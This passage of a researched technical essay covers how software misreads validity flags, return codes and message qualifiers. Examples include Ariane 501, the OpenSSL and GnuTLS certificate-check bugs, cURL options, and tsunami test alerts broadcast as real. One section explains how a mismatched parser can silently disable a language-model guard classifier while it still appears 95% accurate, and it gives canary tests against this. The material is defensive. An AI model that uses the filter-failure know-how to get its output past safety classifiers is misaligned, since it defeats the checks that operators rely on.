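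The standby unit failed first, and the active one failed about 0.05 seconds later. The active unit then sent a diagnostic pattern, intended for engineers, to the rocket's main computer. The computer treated the pattern as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket veered until its angle to the airflow exceeded 20 degrees, and aerodynamic forces tore it apart.

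In this case, the unit producing the data could report that they were bad. The specification required a failing unit to indicate the failure on the databus, the shared line to the main computer, and then to shut down its processor. Lions states that the active unit had "declared a failure" but leaves open whether the main computer received and recognised that indication. The computer was instructed to switch units if the active one failed and the other was working. Perhaps it recognised the failure, found no working unit to switch to and had no instruction to ignore the incoming data. The follow-up measures in ESA's *Ariane 501 Presentation of Inquiry Board report* include a review of how the rocket manages double failures, which is consistent with this explanation but does not confirm it.

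Lions recommends that no sensor be allowed to stop sending its best estimate. This would have helped here, since the units were healthy and the failed calculation was unnecessary. But a best estimate can be badly wrong, and if it looks the same as a good measurement, the consumer can't tell the difference, as the autothrottle couldn't at Schiphol. The recommendation is safe only if the producer also marks the estimate as doubtful.

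Le Lann (1996), in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, disputes the diagnosis of software error and blames the engineering of the system as a whole. He argues that engineers should specify each module completely and prove that the modules will work together before anyone writes the code. The misread pattern supports this view. The navigation unit stopped its processor, as its specification required, so a reviewer who looked only at that unit could have found that it did what the customer had asked and missed the danger in how the main computer would respond.

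### Attaching a validity label to every value

The usual engineering answer is to send each value with a label that tells the consumer whether to use it. ARINC 429, a widely used standard for communication between aircraft systems, sends data in 32-bit words. A word contains a code for the quantity, such as radio height, and the value itself. Two further bits give its status. For ordinary binary numbers, they have these meanings:

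| Status bits | Meaning | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | Normal operation | Use the value |
| 01 | No computed data | Treat the value as unavailable, though the equipment may be healthy |
| 10 | Functional test | Do not use the value to control the aircraft |
| 00 | Failure warning | Discard the value and use another source |

The word also contains a parity bit, which lets the receiver detect some transmission errors. A word can pass this check, carry the "normal operation" bits and still contain the wrong height, because neither the parity bit nor the status bits reveal a fault that the producer has not detected in itself. Transmitters also repeat each value at a set rate, so a receiver can treat a long gap as a failure instead of using the last value it received.

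OPC UA, a communication standard for industrial equipment, gives each value a 32-bit status code. The top two bits mean "good", "uncertain" or "bad", and other bits can give a reason. If a sensor stops updating, for example, the system can keep supplying the last usable value and mark it as uncertain. Values can also carry a timestamp, which lets the recipient judge whether they are too old. OPC UA's binary format saves space by leaving out the status code when it is "good". A missing code therefore means "good", but only because the standard defines it that way and the message lists the fields it contains.

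A validity label would not have helped the operators at Three Mile Island. The light correctly showed whether the valve had power, so labelling it "good" would have been accurate. It needed a clearer name, such as "power to valve", and a second indicator for the valve's position. On Air France 447, the computers detected that the vane readings were invalid, but the warning system responded to invalid readings by going silent. Ariane 5 needed both a label that the main computer would read and a rule for what to do when neither unit had valid data.

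Turkish Airlines 1951 is the hardest test because it is uncertain how the altimeter labelled its reading. A display would normally remove a height marked as failed, and an automatic control would normally stop using it. The left altimeter system displayed −8 feet and the autothrottle acted on it, so the reading very probably carried a "normal" label. If so, the autothrottle could have followed the standard perfectly and still cut the thrust. The altimeter may instead have reported a failure that the autothrottle ignored, in which case the autothrottle would need a simple repair.

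A label that marks data as invalid helps only when the self-test catches the error. Suppose, for illustration, that an altimeter gives a dangerously wrong height on 100 approaches in a million, and its self-test catches 90 of them. An autothrottle that obeys the label will ignore those 90 readings but act on the other 10. If the autothrottle also compares the left altimeter with an equally reliable right one, it can catch most of those 10 as well. Provided the altimeters' faults are independent, both will be wrong on the same approach only about once in 100 million, so the comparison would expose nearly all of the remaining errors.

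When two altimeters disagree, the autothrottle may not need to identify which one is wrong. It could be designed to enter its landing mode only when both show that the aircraft is near the ground. A fault in either altimeter could then block the mode during a real landing, leaving the pilots to close the throttles themselves. That seems a minor drawback compared with cutting the thrust at 1,950 feet. Comparing instruments might also have helped on Birgenair flight 301 in 1996, when a blocked tube led the captain's airspeed indicator to show 350 knots soon after take-off. The autopilot raised the nose and the autothrottle reduced thrust in response, although the co-pilot's speed display had been working during the take-off run. The Boeing 757 stalled and crashed into the sea.

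Comparing sensors fails when one cause affects several of them at once. Ice blocked all three of Air France 447's airspeed tubes, and Ariane 5's two units ran the same faulty software. The Air France investigators studied 13 earlier incidents in which Airbus crews lost reliable airspeed readings. In two of them, the crew re-engaged the autopilot when two airspeed readings agreed but were both wrong. A different kind of measurement gives better protection. At Schiphol, for instance, the fault in the radio altimeter did not affect the pressure altimeter.

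### Would "invalid" warnings flood the operators?

Labelling every value lets a system report many more problems, and operators may stop paying attention. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident at Three Mile Island. The President's Commission on the accident criticised the lack of any way to pick out the important ones, and found that the printer recording them was running more than an hour and a half behind events. One operator said that he "would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel". A shift supervisor said that even before the accident, the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit.

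Air France 447 had a similar problem. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the main stall warning began. The crew's message screen listed consequences of the airspeed fault, such as the loss of the autopilot and automatic thrust, but did not show that the computers had rejected the airspeed readings. In the earlier incidents, nearly all the crews who heard a stall warning found it surprising and irrelevant, so another unexplained warning might not have helped much.

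Most labels are for other machines, which can discard a bad value or switch to a backup without involving anyone, so a label does not have to be an alarm. When people need to know, one message about the cause can replace several about its effects. The Air France crew would have learned more from "Airspeed unreliable" than from the list of messages they received, and it would have pointed them to the right procedure. Labels can therefore reduce the number of alarms if somebody designs the rules for combining them.

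Those rules can also hide a danger, since the 60-knot cut-off was itself meant to suppress spurious warnings. A safer design would suppress them without making the display look normal. An instrument with no valid reading can silently show a blank with a fault mark, and use sound only when the crew must act. This takes little attention, and a pilot who looks at the instrument will not mistake missing data for a safe reading.

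## Return codes and labels whose meaning is reversed

A validity label helps only readers who know which value means "valid". In the aircraft standard ARINC 429, status bits of 00 mean a failure warning, but in the industrial standard OPC UA, 00 in the top two bits of a status code means "good". A program that applied OPC UA's rule to ARINC 429 data would therefore use only the values that the equipment had marked as failed.

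Return codes, the numbers that programs and functions use to report their results, also have no common convention for which values mean a good result. On Unix systems, which include Linux and macOS, a program that succeeds ends with exit code 0, and any other number signals a problem. A program usually has one way to succeed and many ways to fail, so this convention lets each failure have its own number. In the programming language C, 0 counts as false and every other number as true, which suits a function that answers a yes-or-no question. Many functions inside Linux return a negative number for an error. Some programs, such as ClamAV's scanner, use two codes for their findings and a third for errors.

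| Producer | 0 means | 1 means | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most Unix programs | Success | Failure | Any non-zero code |
| A truth value in C | False | True | No separate value |
| Many Linux kernel functions | Success | Data, such as a count | Negative numbers |
| `grep`, which searches text | Match found | No match | 2 |
| ClamAV's scanner | No virus found | Virus found | 2 |
| OpenSSL's `EVP_VerifyFinal` | Signature invalid | Signature valid | −1 |

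`grep` and ClamAV use the same three numbers, but 0 from ClamAV is good news, while 0 from a `grep` search for something forbidden is bad news. A short script can get this polarity right and still go wrong on the third value. Suppose it looks through a scanner's report for the word "FOUND" before publishing a file:

```sh
if grep -q "FOUND" scan-report.txt
then echo "Virus found, upload stopped"
else publish upload.zip
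fi
```

If the scan never ran and left no report, `grep` cannot open the file and returns 2. The script takes the `else` branch for every code except 0, so it publishes an unscanned file. It should publish only when the code is 1, which means `grep` read the report and found no match. New conventions also keep appearing. For example, the coding agent Claude Code stops an action when an approval script exits with 2, but not when it exits with 1.

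### How an error becomes a valid signature

A server that offers a secure connection presents a certificate, a file that ties the server's name to a cryptographic key and carries the signature of a certificate authority. The connecting program has to check the signatures involved. Otherwise an attacker who controls part of the network, known as a man in the middle, can pose as the server and read everything the program sends. Most programs leave these checks to a code library such as OpenSSL.

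OpenSSL's function `EVP_VerifyFinal` returns 1 for a valid signature, 0 for an invalid one and −1 if an error prevents the check. Until January 2009, OpenSSL's own code for connecting to servers used the result like this (simplified):

```c
if (!EVP_VerifyFinal(...))        /* old test */
    reject();

if (EVP_VerifyFinal(...) <= 0)    /* corrected test */
    reject();
```

The exclamation mark means "not", and C treats any number other than 0 as true. "Not 1" is therefore false, so the old test let a valid signature through, and "not 0" is true, so it rejected an invalid one. "Not −1" is also false, so the program carried on as if the signature were valid.

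Malformed signatures hardly ever occur by accident, so ordinary use would rarely expose the fault, but an attacker could create one deliberately. OpenSSL's *Incorrect checks for malformed signatures* (2009) describes how a malicious server or a man in the middle could use one to bypass the check if the certificate used a DSA or ECDSA key. Connections to servers with RSA keys were safe. The patch corrected 13 such tests in ten files, including one in a benchmarking program.

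Other projects had made the same mistake. Launchpad's *CVE 2008-5077*, named after the flaw's number in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, lists fixes in Ubuntu's packages for `ntp`, which sets computers' clocks, and `bind9`, which looks up internet addresses. According to Oracle's *CVE-2008-5077* (2009), `bind9` had misread a different OpenSSL function, `DSA_verify`, which uses the same three-way convention.

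GnuTLS, another library for secure connections, had a similar fault for much longer. Its programmers normally signal an error with a negative number, which each function passes up to its caller. One function in the certificate check was an exception, because it was supposed to answer yes (1) or no (0). It handled errors in the usual style all the same:

```c
int issuer_is_acceptable(cert) {     /* should return 1 or 0 */
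    err = read_signature(cert);
    if (err < 0) return err;         /* returns a negative number */
    ...
}

if (issuer_is_acceptable(cert) == 0)
    reject();
```

This version is also simplified. A negative number is not 0, so the caller did not reject the certificate. Zeek's *Dissecting the GnuTLS Bug* (2014) explains one way to trigger the error. The signature in a certificate begins with a byte giving the number of unused bits at the end of the signature. That number is 0 in every normal certificate. GnuTLS required a whole number of bytes, so changing that byte made it return an error, which it then counted as a successful verification. Hoger (2014) wrote in *CVE-2014-0092 gnutls* that GnuTLS could accept a specially made certificate "even if it wasn't issued by any trusted Certificate Authority".

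The fault dated from 2005, and GnuTLS released repaired versions in March 2014. Nikos Mavrogiannopoulos, the library's chief architect, found it during an audit and told Threatpost that the error was his own. Two sets of certificate tests, one developed for the US Department of Defense, had missed it because neither contained a certificate malformed in the way that triggered the fault. The faulty line was the same one that GnuTLS uses everywhere else, so anyone reading the code would have had to notice that this function was one of the few that return a yes-or-no answer. Melissa Elliott of the security company Veracode added that C compilers can warn about such code. They also warn about so much harmless code that most programmers ignore the warnings, a problem the operators at Three Mile Island also had with their alarm panel.

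In the OpenSSL case, the function returned three values and the caller treated two of them as the same. In the GnuTLS case, the function was supposed to return one of two values but sometimes returned a third. Both bugs are mismatched conventions, and changing a few characters fixes either one. But the application that requested the secure connection received only the merged result, so it could not recover the original value.

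### When "true" was not enough

A program that relies on a check can also reverse it by configuring it wrongly. *The Most Dangerous Code in the World* (Georgiev, Iyengar and colleagues, 2012) tested how programs other than web browsers check certificates. The researchers diverted the programs' connections to their own server, which posed as the real one and offered three certificates. Two were self-signed, meaning no authority vouched for them; one of these had the right name and the other had a wrong name. The third was genuine but belonged to a different site. A correct program should refuse all three. When a program accepted any of them, the researchers read or reverse-engineered its code to find out why.

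They found faults in more than two dozen programs and libraries, including software that online shops used to send customers' payment details to Amazon and PayPal. Two of these faults came from cURL, a library for transferring data. It has one option for checking that a trusted authority signed the certificate and another for checking that the certificate names the right server. The first takes true or false. The second took a number: 0 for no check, 1 to check only that the certificate contained some name, and 2 to check that the name matched. Amazon's code, written in the language PHP, treated them alike:

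```php
curl_setopt($curlHandle, CURLOPT_SSL_VERIFYPEER, true);
curl_setopt($curlHandle, CURLOPT_SSL_VERIFYHOST, true);
```

PHP silently turned the second `true` into 1. The default was already 2, so leaving the line out would have given full protection. With the value 1, an attacker still needed a certificate from a trusted authority, but it could be for any site, and anyone with a website could get one. An earlier version of PayPal's code had switched both checks off, and in April 2012 a new version set both to `TRUE` to fix that.

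The text browser Lynx had a bug that mirrors OpenSSL's. It looked for the reason a certificate was bad only if GnuTLS's checking function returned a negative number, which the function did for problems such as a missing certificate. For a self-signed certificate, the function returned 0 and recorded the problem in a separate status field. Lynx had an error message for certificates from unknown issuers, but its code never reached it. Lynx treated the 0, which meant that the check had run (the transport status), as if it meant that the certificate had passed (the outcome status).

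Georgiev and colleagues found these mistakes in important software but do not give a failure rate, so their results do not show how common the mistakes were. Many of the programs failed because they skipped certificate checks, not because their developers misread a result. Payment modules for several online shopping systems turned the checks off, and the Android app of the US bank Chase replaced the standard check with code that returned without examining the certificate.

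cURL changed its option twice. According to curl, version 7.28.1 and later versions returned an error to any program that tried to set the value 1, and left the existing setting alone. The purpose, as curl (2019) explains, was to make applications notice that the old behaviour had gone. Amazon's two lines don't look at what `curl_setopt` returns, so that program would not have noticed. It would have been safe anyway, because the setting would have stayed at its default of 2. Since version 7.66.0, cURL has treated 1 and 2 as the same, so `true` now does what those programmers meant. This also protects new programs whose authors, human or language model, copy the line from old examples.

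### Errors that nobody reads, and errors handled badly

All of these programs checked some return code. A program that doesn't check a return code behaves as though the call had succeeded. *EIO*, a 2008 paper by Gunawi, Rubio-González and colleagues, measured how often this happens in the parts of Linux that store files. Their tool traced 34 common error codes through the source code, from the function that produces each code to the one that handles or drops it. In 1,153 (13%) of the 9,022 function calls that could return one of these codes, the calling code did not save it.

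That count leaves out 39 cases where the program checked for the same error in another way. It can also miss badly handled errors, because the tool accepted any "if" statement that mentioned the code as proper handling, even one that did nothing useful. But some of the ignored errors were probably harmless. For example, 53 of 54 calls to a function that removes a file system from Linux's list ignored its result, so the researchers suggest that ignoring it may be safe.

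Programmers ignored 4.3% of error codes from reading operations and 19.6% of those from writing and related operations, even though write errors matter most to users. The ignored read errors were all in code that fetches data early in case it is needed, where a later read can try again. Gunawi and colleagues then made a simulated disk fail while a file server was saving a client's data. Linux's server code discarded all three error codes that could have revealed the failure, so the server never reported to the client that its data had not reached the disk.

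About 871 of the 1,153 ignored codes came from functions whose results programmers ignored more than half the time. The researchers infer that many omissions were deliberate, perhaps because the file system had no way to recover and its programmers saw no point in checking for errors. If so, teaching people what the codes mean would not help much, because the programs would still have no useful way to respond to an error.

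Luu (2017) repeated a small part of the count nine years later, for three functions whose errors can mean lost data. The share of calls where the program did something with the result rose from 31% (30 of 97) in 2008 to 52% (32 of 62) in 2017. This is a low standard, because saving the return code and then ignoring it also counts.

Software must also respond correctly to the errors it checks for. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) examined a random sample of 198 serious failures that users had reported in five systems for storing and processing data across many computers. In 48 of them, all or most users lost access or data. The paper traced 44 of these 48 failures (92%) to a non-fatal error that the software had explicitly signalled but then handled wrongly, compared with 25% of the less severe failures.

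In all but one case the program had detected the error. Four of the five systems are written in Java, whose compiler requires handlers for many kinds of error but can't ensure that they are good. A quarter of the catastrophes happened because the handler was empty or only logged the error. In one, a database failed to split a table in two, logged "split failed" and then deleted the old table's records, which lost the data. In other cases the handler's response was too drastic. One system stores its data on many machines, which register with a central computer. A brief glitch in that computer produced a minor error, which each machine's handler treated as fatal, and the whole cluster shut down.

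In another of these failures, which resembles a false block, a client with faulty memory misread almost everything it fetched and reported the stored data as corrupt. The central computer accepted these reports and marked the good copies as unrecoverable for everyone. Checking one of the copies on a second machine would have exposed the mistake.

The 92% is a share of catastrophes, not of error handlers. Yuan and colleagues point out that their sample could not include the many errors that programs handled correctly. Still, they judged that simple tests of the error-handling code could have exposed the faults behind 58% of the catastrophes, so that code is worth testing.

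### Guard models that answer "yes" or "unsafe"

The polarity problem has reappeared in safety classifiers for language models. Many of these classifiers are guard models, which are language models trained to judge whether a message breaks a safety policy. They output their verdicts as text, and different developers have chosen different words for them.

| Guard model | Allowed message | Violation |
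|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (Meta) | "safe" | "unsafe", then a category code |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | "Safe" | "Unsafe", or "Controversial" for disputed cases |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | "No" | "Yes" |
| Granite Guardian (IBM) | "No" | "Yes" |
| WildGuard (Allen Institute for AI) | "Harmful request: no" | "Harmful request: yes" |

Each labeling choice is sensible on its own. ShieldGemma is prompted to say whether a message violates a policy, so "Yes" naturally means a violation. But the program that uses the answer doesn't receive the question, and its programmer may have assumed a different one, such as whether the message is safe.

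Suppose a company replaces its guard model with one that answers "Yes" for a violation but forgets to change the parser (the code that turns the answer into a decision). Of 1,000 messages, 50 break the policy, and the new model judges all 1,000 correctly.

| Rule in the old parser | Messages released | False passes | False blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block if the answer begins with "unsafe" | 1,000 | 50 | 0 |
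| Release only if the answer is "safe" | 0 | 0 | 950 |
| Release if the answer is "yes" (written for the question "Is this safe?") | 50 | 50 | 950 |

The third rule gets every message wrong, but the company would probably find out within minutes because nearly all its users would be blocked and complain. The second would cause the same complaints. The first is the most dangerous because the service keeps working for everyone, including the people the guard should stop. The filter is effectively switched off, but its overall accuracy is still 95%.

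A parser can misread labels even when the model hasn't changed. The word "unsafe" contains "safe", so a rule that releases any answer containing "safe" releases everything. WildGuard's reply contains three yes-or-no answers: whether the request was harmful, whether the model refused, and whether its response was harmful. A parser that blocks on any "yes" would block a refusal to a harmful request, because the second answer is "yes" when the model refuses. Qwen3Guard's "Controversial" is a third value, like OpenSSL's −1, but it marks a judgement rather than an error. A parser that blocks only "Unsafe" lets controversial messages through, perhaps without anyone having decided that it should.

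Some guard models let the developer choose which answer means "safe". OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a written policy along with the message, and the developer can specify the form of the answer in that policy. Rewording the policy from "Is this acceptable?" to "Does this break the rules?" can reverse the meaning of the answer even though the model and the parser stay the same.

A simple precaution is to send two messages, one plainly allowed and one plainly forbidden, through the guard and the parser together whenever either changes. The forbidden message exposes the first rule in the table, the allowed one exposes the second, and both expose the third. These messages don't test rarer answers such as "Controversial" or replies that the parser cannot read, so those need their own test cases.

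### Read the documentation, or change the interface?

Developers could have avoided several of these mistakes by reading more carefully. OpenSSL had documented the three return values of `EVP_VerifyFinal`, and cURL's manual had an instruction to keep the name check at 2 in production. One Python library did not check certificates at all, and its web page had a warning about this in a bright pink box, but programmers still used it for security-critical connections. In *Holes discovered in SSL certificate validation*, Edge (2012) places some responsibility on application developers, since testing a program against a few bad certificates is not difficult. That test would have caught the mistakes at Amazon and PayPal.

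Georgiev and colleagues mainly blame the interfaces, and call cURL's pair of options "almost perversely bad". In a mailing-list message titled *The Most Dangerous Code in the World*, after their paper, cURL's lead developer Stenberg (2012) complained that they had published this criticism without first sending cURL a bug report or suggestion. That is a fair complaint about how they raised the problem, but he did not argue in the message that the option was a good one, and cURL dropped the troublesome value soon afterwards.

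The evidence favours blaming the interface, mostly because experts made these mistakes. OpenSSL's developers misused a function that they had written and documented themselves, and Mavrogiannopoulos made his mistake despite knowing GnuTLS's conventions better than almost anyone. It seems unrealistic to expect every shop's web developer to do better. Documentation also goes out of date. According to hanno (2019), PHP's manual still described the value 1 as a check for the existence of a name years after cURL had stopped supporting it. Testing with a few bad certificates would not have found the GnuTLS fault, which two test suites missed.

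Using a different programming language would prevent some of these errors. In the comments under Edge's article, a programmer who uses Ada, which has strict rules about data types, laughed at the cURL mistake because Ada would have rejected `true` where the function expected a number. Another reader more precisely blamed silent conversion between types, which some otherwise strict languages also allow. A third had seen colleagues suppress a checking tool's warnings by adding conversions in hundreds of places, which eventually made the program run out of memory.

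Luu describes a similar dispute between people who want more disciplined programmers and people who want better tools, and sides with the tools, which don't need to catch every bug to be worth having. Linux's programmers, for example, can mark a function so that the compiler warns anyone who ignores its result. The warning covers only direct callers, and Luu found one marked function whose errors pass through nine further levels of calls to a function whose callers often drop them. If a language required programmers to write down every decision to ignore an error, later readers could at least tell which omissions were intentional.

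Better interfaces don't stop programmers from turning a check off on purpose, as happened in the shopping systems, and they help only the programs that install the new version. Until then, a consumer is safer if it tests for the one value that means permission instead of the one that means denial. Accepting only 1 would have stopped both the OpenSSL and the GnuTLS attacks, and publishing only on `grep`'s code 1 repairs the script for the missing scan report. However, this test causes a false block whenever a producer adds a new value that means permission. It also would not have fixed Lynx, which needed to read a second field, or a parser that treats "yes" as permission when the guard model uses it to report a violation.

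## Tests, cancellations and prohibitions read as live instructions

The browser Lynx accepted bad certificates because it read one field and skipped another that recorded the problem. Sometimes the skipped field is a qualifier that means the recipient should not act on the rest of the message, such as "test" in a tsunami warning or "do not perform" in a prescription. Qualifiers are easy to miss because the message still makes sense without them. A program that doesn't check for "test" processes the message without an error, as a real warning with a place, a time and an instruction to leave the coast.

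The harm depends on which qualifier the reader misses. When people mistake a test for a real warning, the result resembles a false block, because they stop what they are doing for no reason. Missing the words "do not perform" on a prescription is a false pass, because the reader takes a prohibition as an order.

### Status and message type in public warnings

The Common Alerting Protocol (CAP) is a standard format for public warnings that sirens, broadcasters and phone apps can all use. Its specification, OASIS's *Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2* (2010), requires every message to include a `status`, which indicates who should act on it, and a `msgType`, which gives its relation to earlier messages.

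| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `status` | Actual | All targeted recipients can act on it |
| `status` | Exercise | Only the exercise's participants should act |
| `status` | System | Supports the alert network's internal functions |
| `status` | Test | Technical test, which all recipients disregard |
| `status` | Draft | Template or draft, not for action |
| `msgType` | Alert | New information |
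| `msgType` | Update | Replaces an earlier message |
| `msgType` | Cancel | Cancels an earlier message |
| `msgType` | Ack | Acknowledges an earlier message |
| `msgType` | Error | Rejects an earlier message |

Because `status` is compulsory, a receiver can reject a message that lacks it. But the standard's conformance rule requires only that a receiver can "successfully validate and ingest" a valid message. An app that sent every test to the public could meet that rule, even though it would go against the definition of "Test". OASIS also notes that some displays may show only the headline, which is a separate field, so a phone could show "Tsunami warning" without the status.

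Cancellations are even harder to interpret, because "cancel" has several meanings. In OASIS's example of a false alarm, telephone systems stop calling people, broadcasters announce the cancellation and highway signs return to normal. According to an email in OASIS's *CAP Cancel question* (2019), "Cancel" in US phone alerts means taking the alert out of service immediately, which is different from a positive "all clear". Someone who mistakes the end of a broadcast for an all-clear might return to a dangerous area. Google's *Event changes or expiration* ranks "Cancel" last of three ways to end an alert, after an expiry time and an "Update" that gives the all-clear.

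In 2014, the OASIS committee discussed renaming "Cancel". It also considered banning Cancel messages from carrying an `info` block, the part that describes the hazard. A receiver that ignored `msgType` would then have no hazard to announce. But many senders use the block to explain why they are cancelling.

### The tsunami test of February 2018

At about 8:30 a.m. on 6 February 2018, the US National Tsunami Warning Center, part of the National Weather Service, sent a routine test. NPR (2018) reported that AccuWeather, a private forecasting company, passed it on as a real warning to app users along the East Coast, the Gulf of Mexico and the Caribbean. According to infonews.ca's *The Latest*, the Weather Channel said its users had seen the warning too.

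Weather Service alerts contain prose for people and a line of code, called VTEC, for machines. The agency introduced VTEC between 2005 and 2008 to help software process its alerts, according to the Iowa Environmental Mesonet. The National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 18-94* (2018) gives an example from a test:

```
/T.NEW.PAAQ.TS.W.9013.100726T0202Z-000000T0000Z/
```

The T marks a test, and an operational message has an O in that position. `PAAQ` identifies the warning centre, `TS.W` means "tsunami warning", 9013 is the event's tracking number, and the last part gives times. A program that looks only for `TS.W` will match both tests and real warnings.

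AccuWeather (2018) first said that the message had "TEST" in its header but carried the computer codes of a real warning. The Weather Service investigated and replied that it had coded the message properly, and that some private systems had not recognised the coding. That evening, AccuWeather changed its account and called the coding "conflicted", with one element indicating a real warning and another a possible test. It said its system had defaulted to the reading that would save lives if the tsunami were real.

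Daryl Herzmann, a systems analyst at Iowa State University, offered an explanation that fits much of both accounts. He found that the message did contain the T, but that the Weather Service had reused the tracking number of an earlier tsunami warning, according to WHYY's *False alarms highlight weaknesses in national alert system* (2018). A reply in Jennings's forum thread *Confusing 'tsunami warning' alert sent to major cities* gives the number as 3, which had belonged to a real warning in January. Software that looked up event 3 would find that warning and might treat the test as part of it. This is the most likely explanation, but it is unconfirmed, because the Weather Service would not comment on the reused number and AccuWeather's statements do not name the element its system misread.

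If it is right, both sides made a mistake. The Weather Service gave two events the same identifier, and AccuWeather's software let that identifier override the VTEC letter that marks tests. AccuWeather's chief executive had written to the agency in 2014 that relying on the header and the VTEC test marking had proven "a less than perfect system". His message supports the company's complaint that the agency had years to fix the problem, but it also shows that the company knew how tests were marked.

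AccuWeather's default is easier to defend. If suppressing a real warning does 1,000 times as much harm as sending a false one, sending is the better choice whenever the chance of a real tsunami exceeds about 0.1%. The chance may well be lower than that when a message has "TEST" in its header and arrives at the time of a routine test, though the ratio of 1,000 is only a guess. False warnings can also slow people's response to later, real ones. One recipient told WHYY that he would now have to check whether each alert was a test and could waste "precious time" if it was real.

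AccuWeather could also have passed on the warning while noting the doubt about it. Users who opened the alert saw that it was a test, but the notification, which is all that many people read, left this out.

### A test that lost its label

Three months later, a tsunami test set off Alaska's Emergency Alert System, which interrupts television and radio. AccuWeather's *Miscoded test Tsunami Warning wrongly distributed in Alaska and causes public concern* (2018) quotes Herzmann's finding that the test went out twice. The first copy broke off about halfway through, before the test flag, and the second was complete. Czarnecki's *False tsunami alarm* (2018), a message to a mailing list for alerting specialists, forwards an email in which Rob Dale blamed the Weather Service for cutting off the test message and wrote that this happened regularly.

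A Weather Service spokeswoman gave Insurance Journal (2018) a different account, saying that the test was properly coded but something had re-sent it in a shortened form without the coding. She later blamed a vendor for decoding it wrongly. Claims Journal (2018) likewise reported that the vendor's server had failed to recognise the test and that the vendor had corrected its software. These accounts are compatible if the vendor's software treated a message with no test flag as real. A more cautious program could have waited for the missing code, but it could not have recovered the T from the shortened copy.

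The Weather Service's changes, which took effect in April 2019, addressed both incidents. Test numbers now start at 9001, so they no longer overlap with those of real events, and the code line is now near the top, so it is less likely to be lost if the message is cut short. The agency resumed the warning centre's tests in the new format in January 2020, according to its *Resumption of NTWC Communications Tests*.

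Today's test messages repeat the test label many times. The National Tsunami Warning Center's *Public Tsunami Message Number 1* (2026), a test from August, has "TEST" at both ends of its title, a sentence in capitals with underscores between the words, and an instruction that alert systems "are NOT to be activated". Repetition helps human readers and software that searches the prose, but not software that reads only the code. A careless reader can also miss the "NOT" in the instruction.

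### A 1925 earthquake reported as news

On 21 June 2017, the US Geological Survey sent out an alert for a magnitude 6.8 earthquake near Santa Barbara, California, that had happened in 1925. Quakebot, a program that the *Los Angeles Times* uses to write stories from these alerts, published an article and a tweet about it. Researchers at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) had been correcting the earthquake's location in a database, and the notification software treated the correction as a new event (GCN, *Automation error sends tremors through California*, 2017).

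The alert was dated 29 June 2025. A Caltech seismologist quoted by GCN said that his colleagues had entered the correction properly, but that the software used Unix time, which counts seconds from 1970, and "1925 wrapped around" to 2025. But according to Gant News, a Caltech spokeswoman said that a seismologist had set the year to 2025, and a Geological Survey spokesman blamed "human error and software". A 32-bit count of seconds wraps around after about 136 years, which would have turned 1925 into 2061, so the 100-year error fits a wrong or two-digit year better than a simple overflow.

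The *Times* announced that "The USGS alert was incorrect" (iMediaEthics, 2017), and the error did begin with the alert. It presented the earthquake as new, with no qualifier such as "correction to an old record" for Quakebot to miss. But a program could have detected that the earthquake was dated eight years in the future. The alert emails also warned that no seismologist had reviewed them, and the earthquake never appeared on the Geological Survey's website, according to Claims Journal (2017). Checking the website before publishing would have exposed the mistake. People who received the alert at other seismic networks worked out within minutes that it was wrong.

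### Cases from 2025 and 2026

More recent cases have involved both the senders and the recipients of alerts. In Hawaii in 2025, many people who received a test alert noticed a tone and a string of acronyms before they saw the word "test", according to the travel site Beat of Hawaii. The state's emergency agency had sent the alert deliberately but had apparently not told county agencies to expect it, and Honolulu's emergency managers initially called it a "false activation". Hawaii had reason to be careful with tests because in January 2018 a state worker had mistaken a drill for a real attack and sent out a missile warning. The state took 38 minutes to correct it through the same alert system.

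In a simpler mistake, an operator in Alaska who was running a weekly test for radio and television also selected the test for mobile phones, the Juneau Independent reports. The test went to phones across the state, and no receiving system misread it.

Cedar News' *Kaksi outoa ilmiötä vaaratiedotetestissä* (2026) reports that some phones showed Finland's national alert test of November 2026 under a "presidential" heading. "Presidential" is an American name for the highest class of phone alert, so the heading was probably a downstream error, added by the phones' software and not by the Finnish authorities. It gave the test the wrong rank but did not turn it into a real warning.

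### Health records that reverse an order

FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard from the organisation HL7, lets hospitals, apps and insurers exchange health records. A simplified FHIR prescription might contain:

```json
{
  "resourceType": "MedicationRequest",
  "status": "active",
  "intent": "order",
  "doNotPerform": true,
  "medication": "ibuprofen",
  "subject": "Patient/123"
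}
```

This record is a request that patient 123 not take ibuprofen. Without the `doNotPerform` line, it would be an order for the drug, because FHIR treats a request that lacks `doNotPerform` as a normal one. CAP's required `status` is safer in this respect, since a message that loses it becomes invalid instead of becoming a live warning.

The `status` field can also reverse the meaning of a record. The value `entered-in-error` means that someone recorded the item by mistake, perhaps in the wrong patient's file. A blood result with this status still has a plausible number and unit, so a program that plots results without checking the status will include it.

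The FHIR specification marks fields like these as modifier elements. Software that uses the data must take account of them, but it doesn't have to support every value. For example, a pharmacy program that can't handle prohibitions can reject any prescription with `doNotPerform` set to true. A server that only stores or forwards whole records is exempt because it doesn't interpret them.

Organisations can also add their own fields, called extensions, to FHIR. A program may ignore an ordinary extension that it does not recognise. But anyone who adds a field that changes the meaning of others must put it under the name `modifierExtension`. A program that finds an unknown extension there must either refuse to process the affected data or attach a warning to whatever it produces from them. This protects against qualifiers invented after the program was written, but only if the program checks for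 `modifierExtension`.

A language model can probably understand "doNotPerform: true" without special training, since it is almost plain English. The greater danger may be the wrapper that passes records to the model. If the wrapper shortens each prescription to a drug and a dose, every prohibition reaches the model as an order. MedAgentBench, a 2025 benchmark that has agents work in a simulated FHIR record system, mostly tests whether they can find values and place orders, so a high score would not show that an agent notices when a modifier reverses an order's meaning. A direct test would use pairs of records that differ only in a modifier and count how often the agent's action changes as it should.

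### Reject the unknown, or send a different kind of message?

FHIR's rule makes the consumer responsible for not ignoring a qualifier it does not understand. The alternative is to give prohibitions and tests their own message types, instead of marking them with an extra field in a prescription or an extra letter in a warning. The British government's guidance *Testing the emergency alerts service* describes a similar approach for phones. Operator tests are a separate kind of alert for phones with the operator test setting turned on. People can opt out of them, and the alert titles always contain the word "operator".

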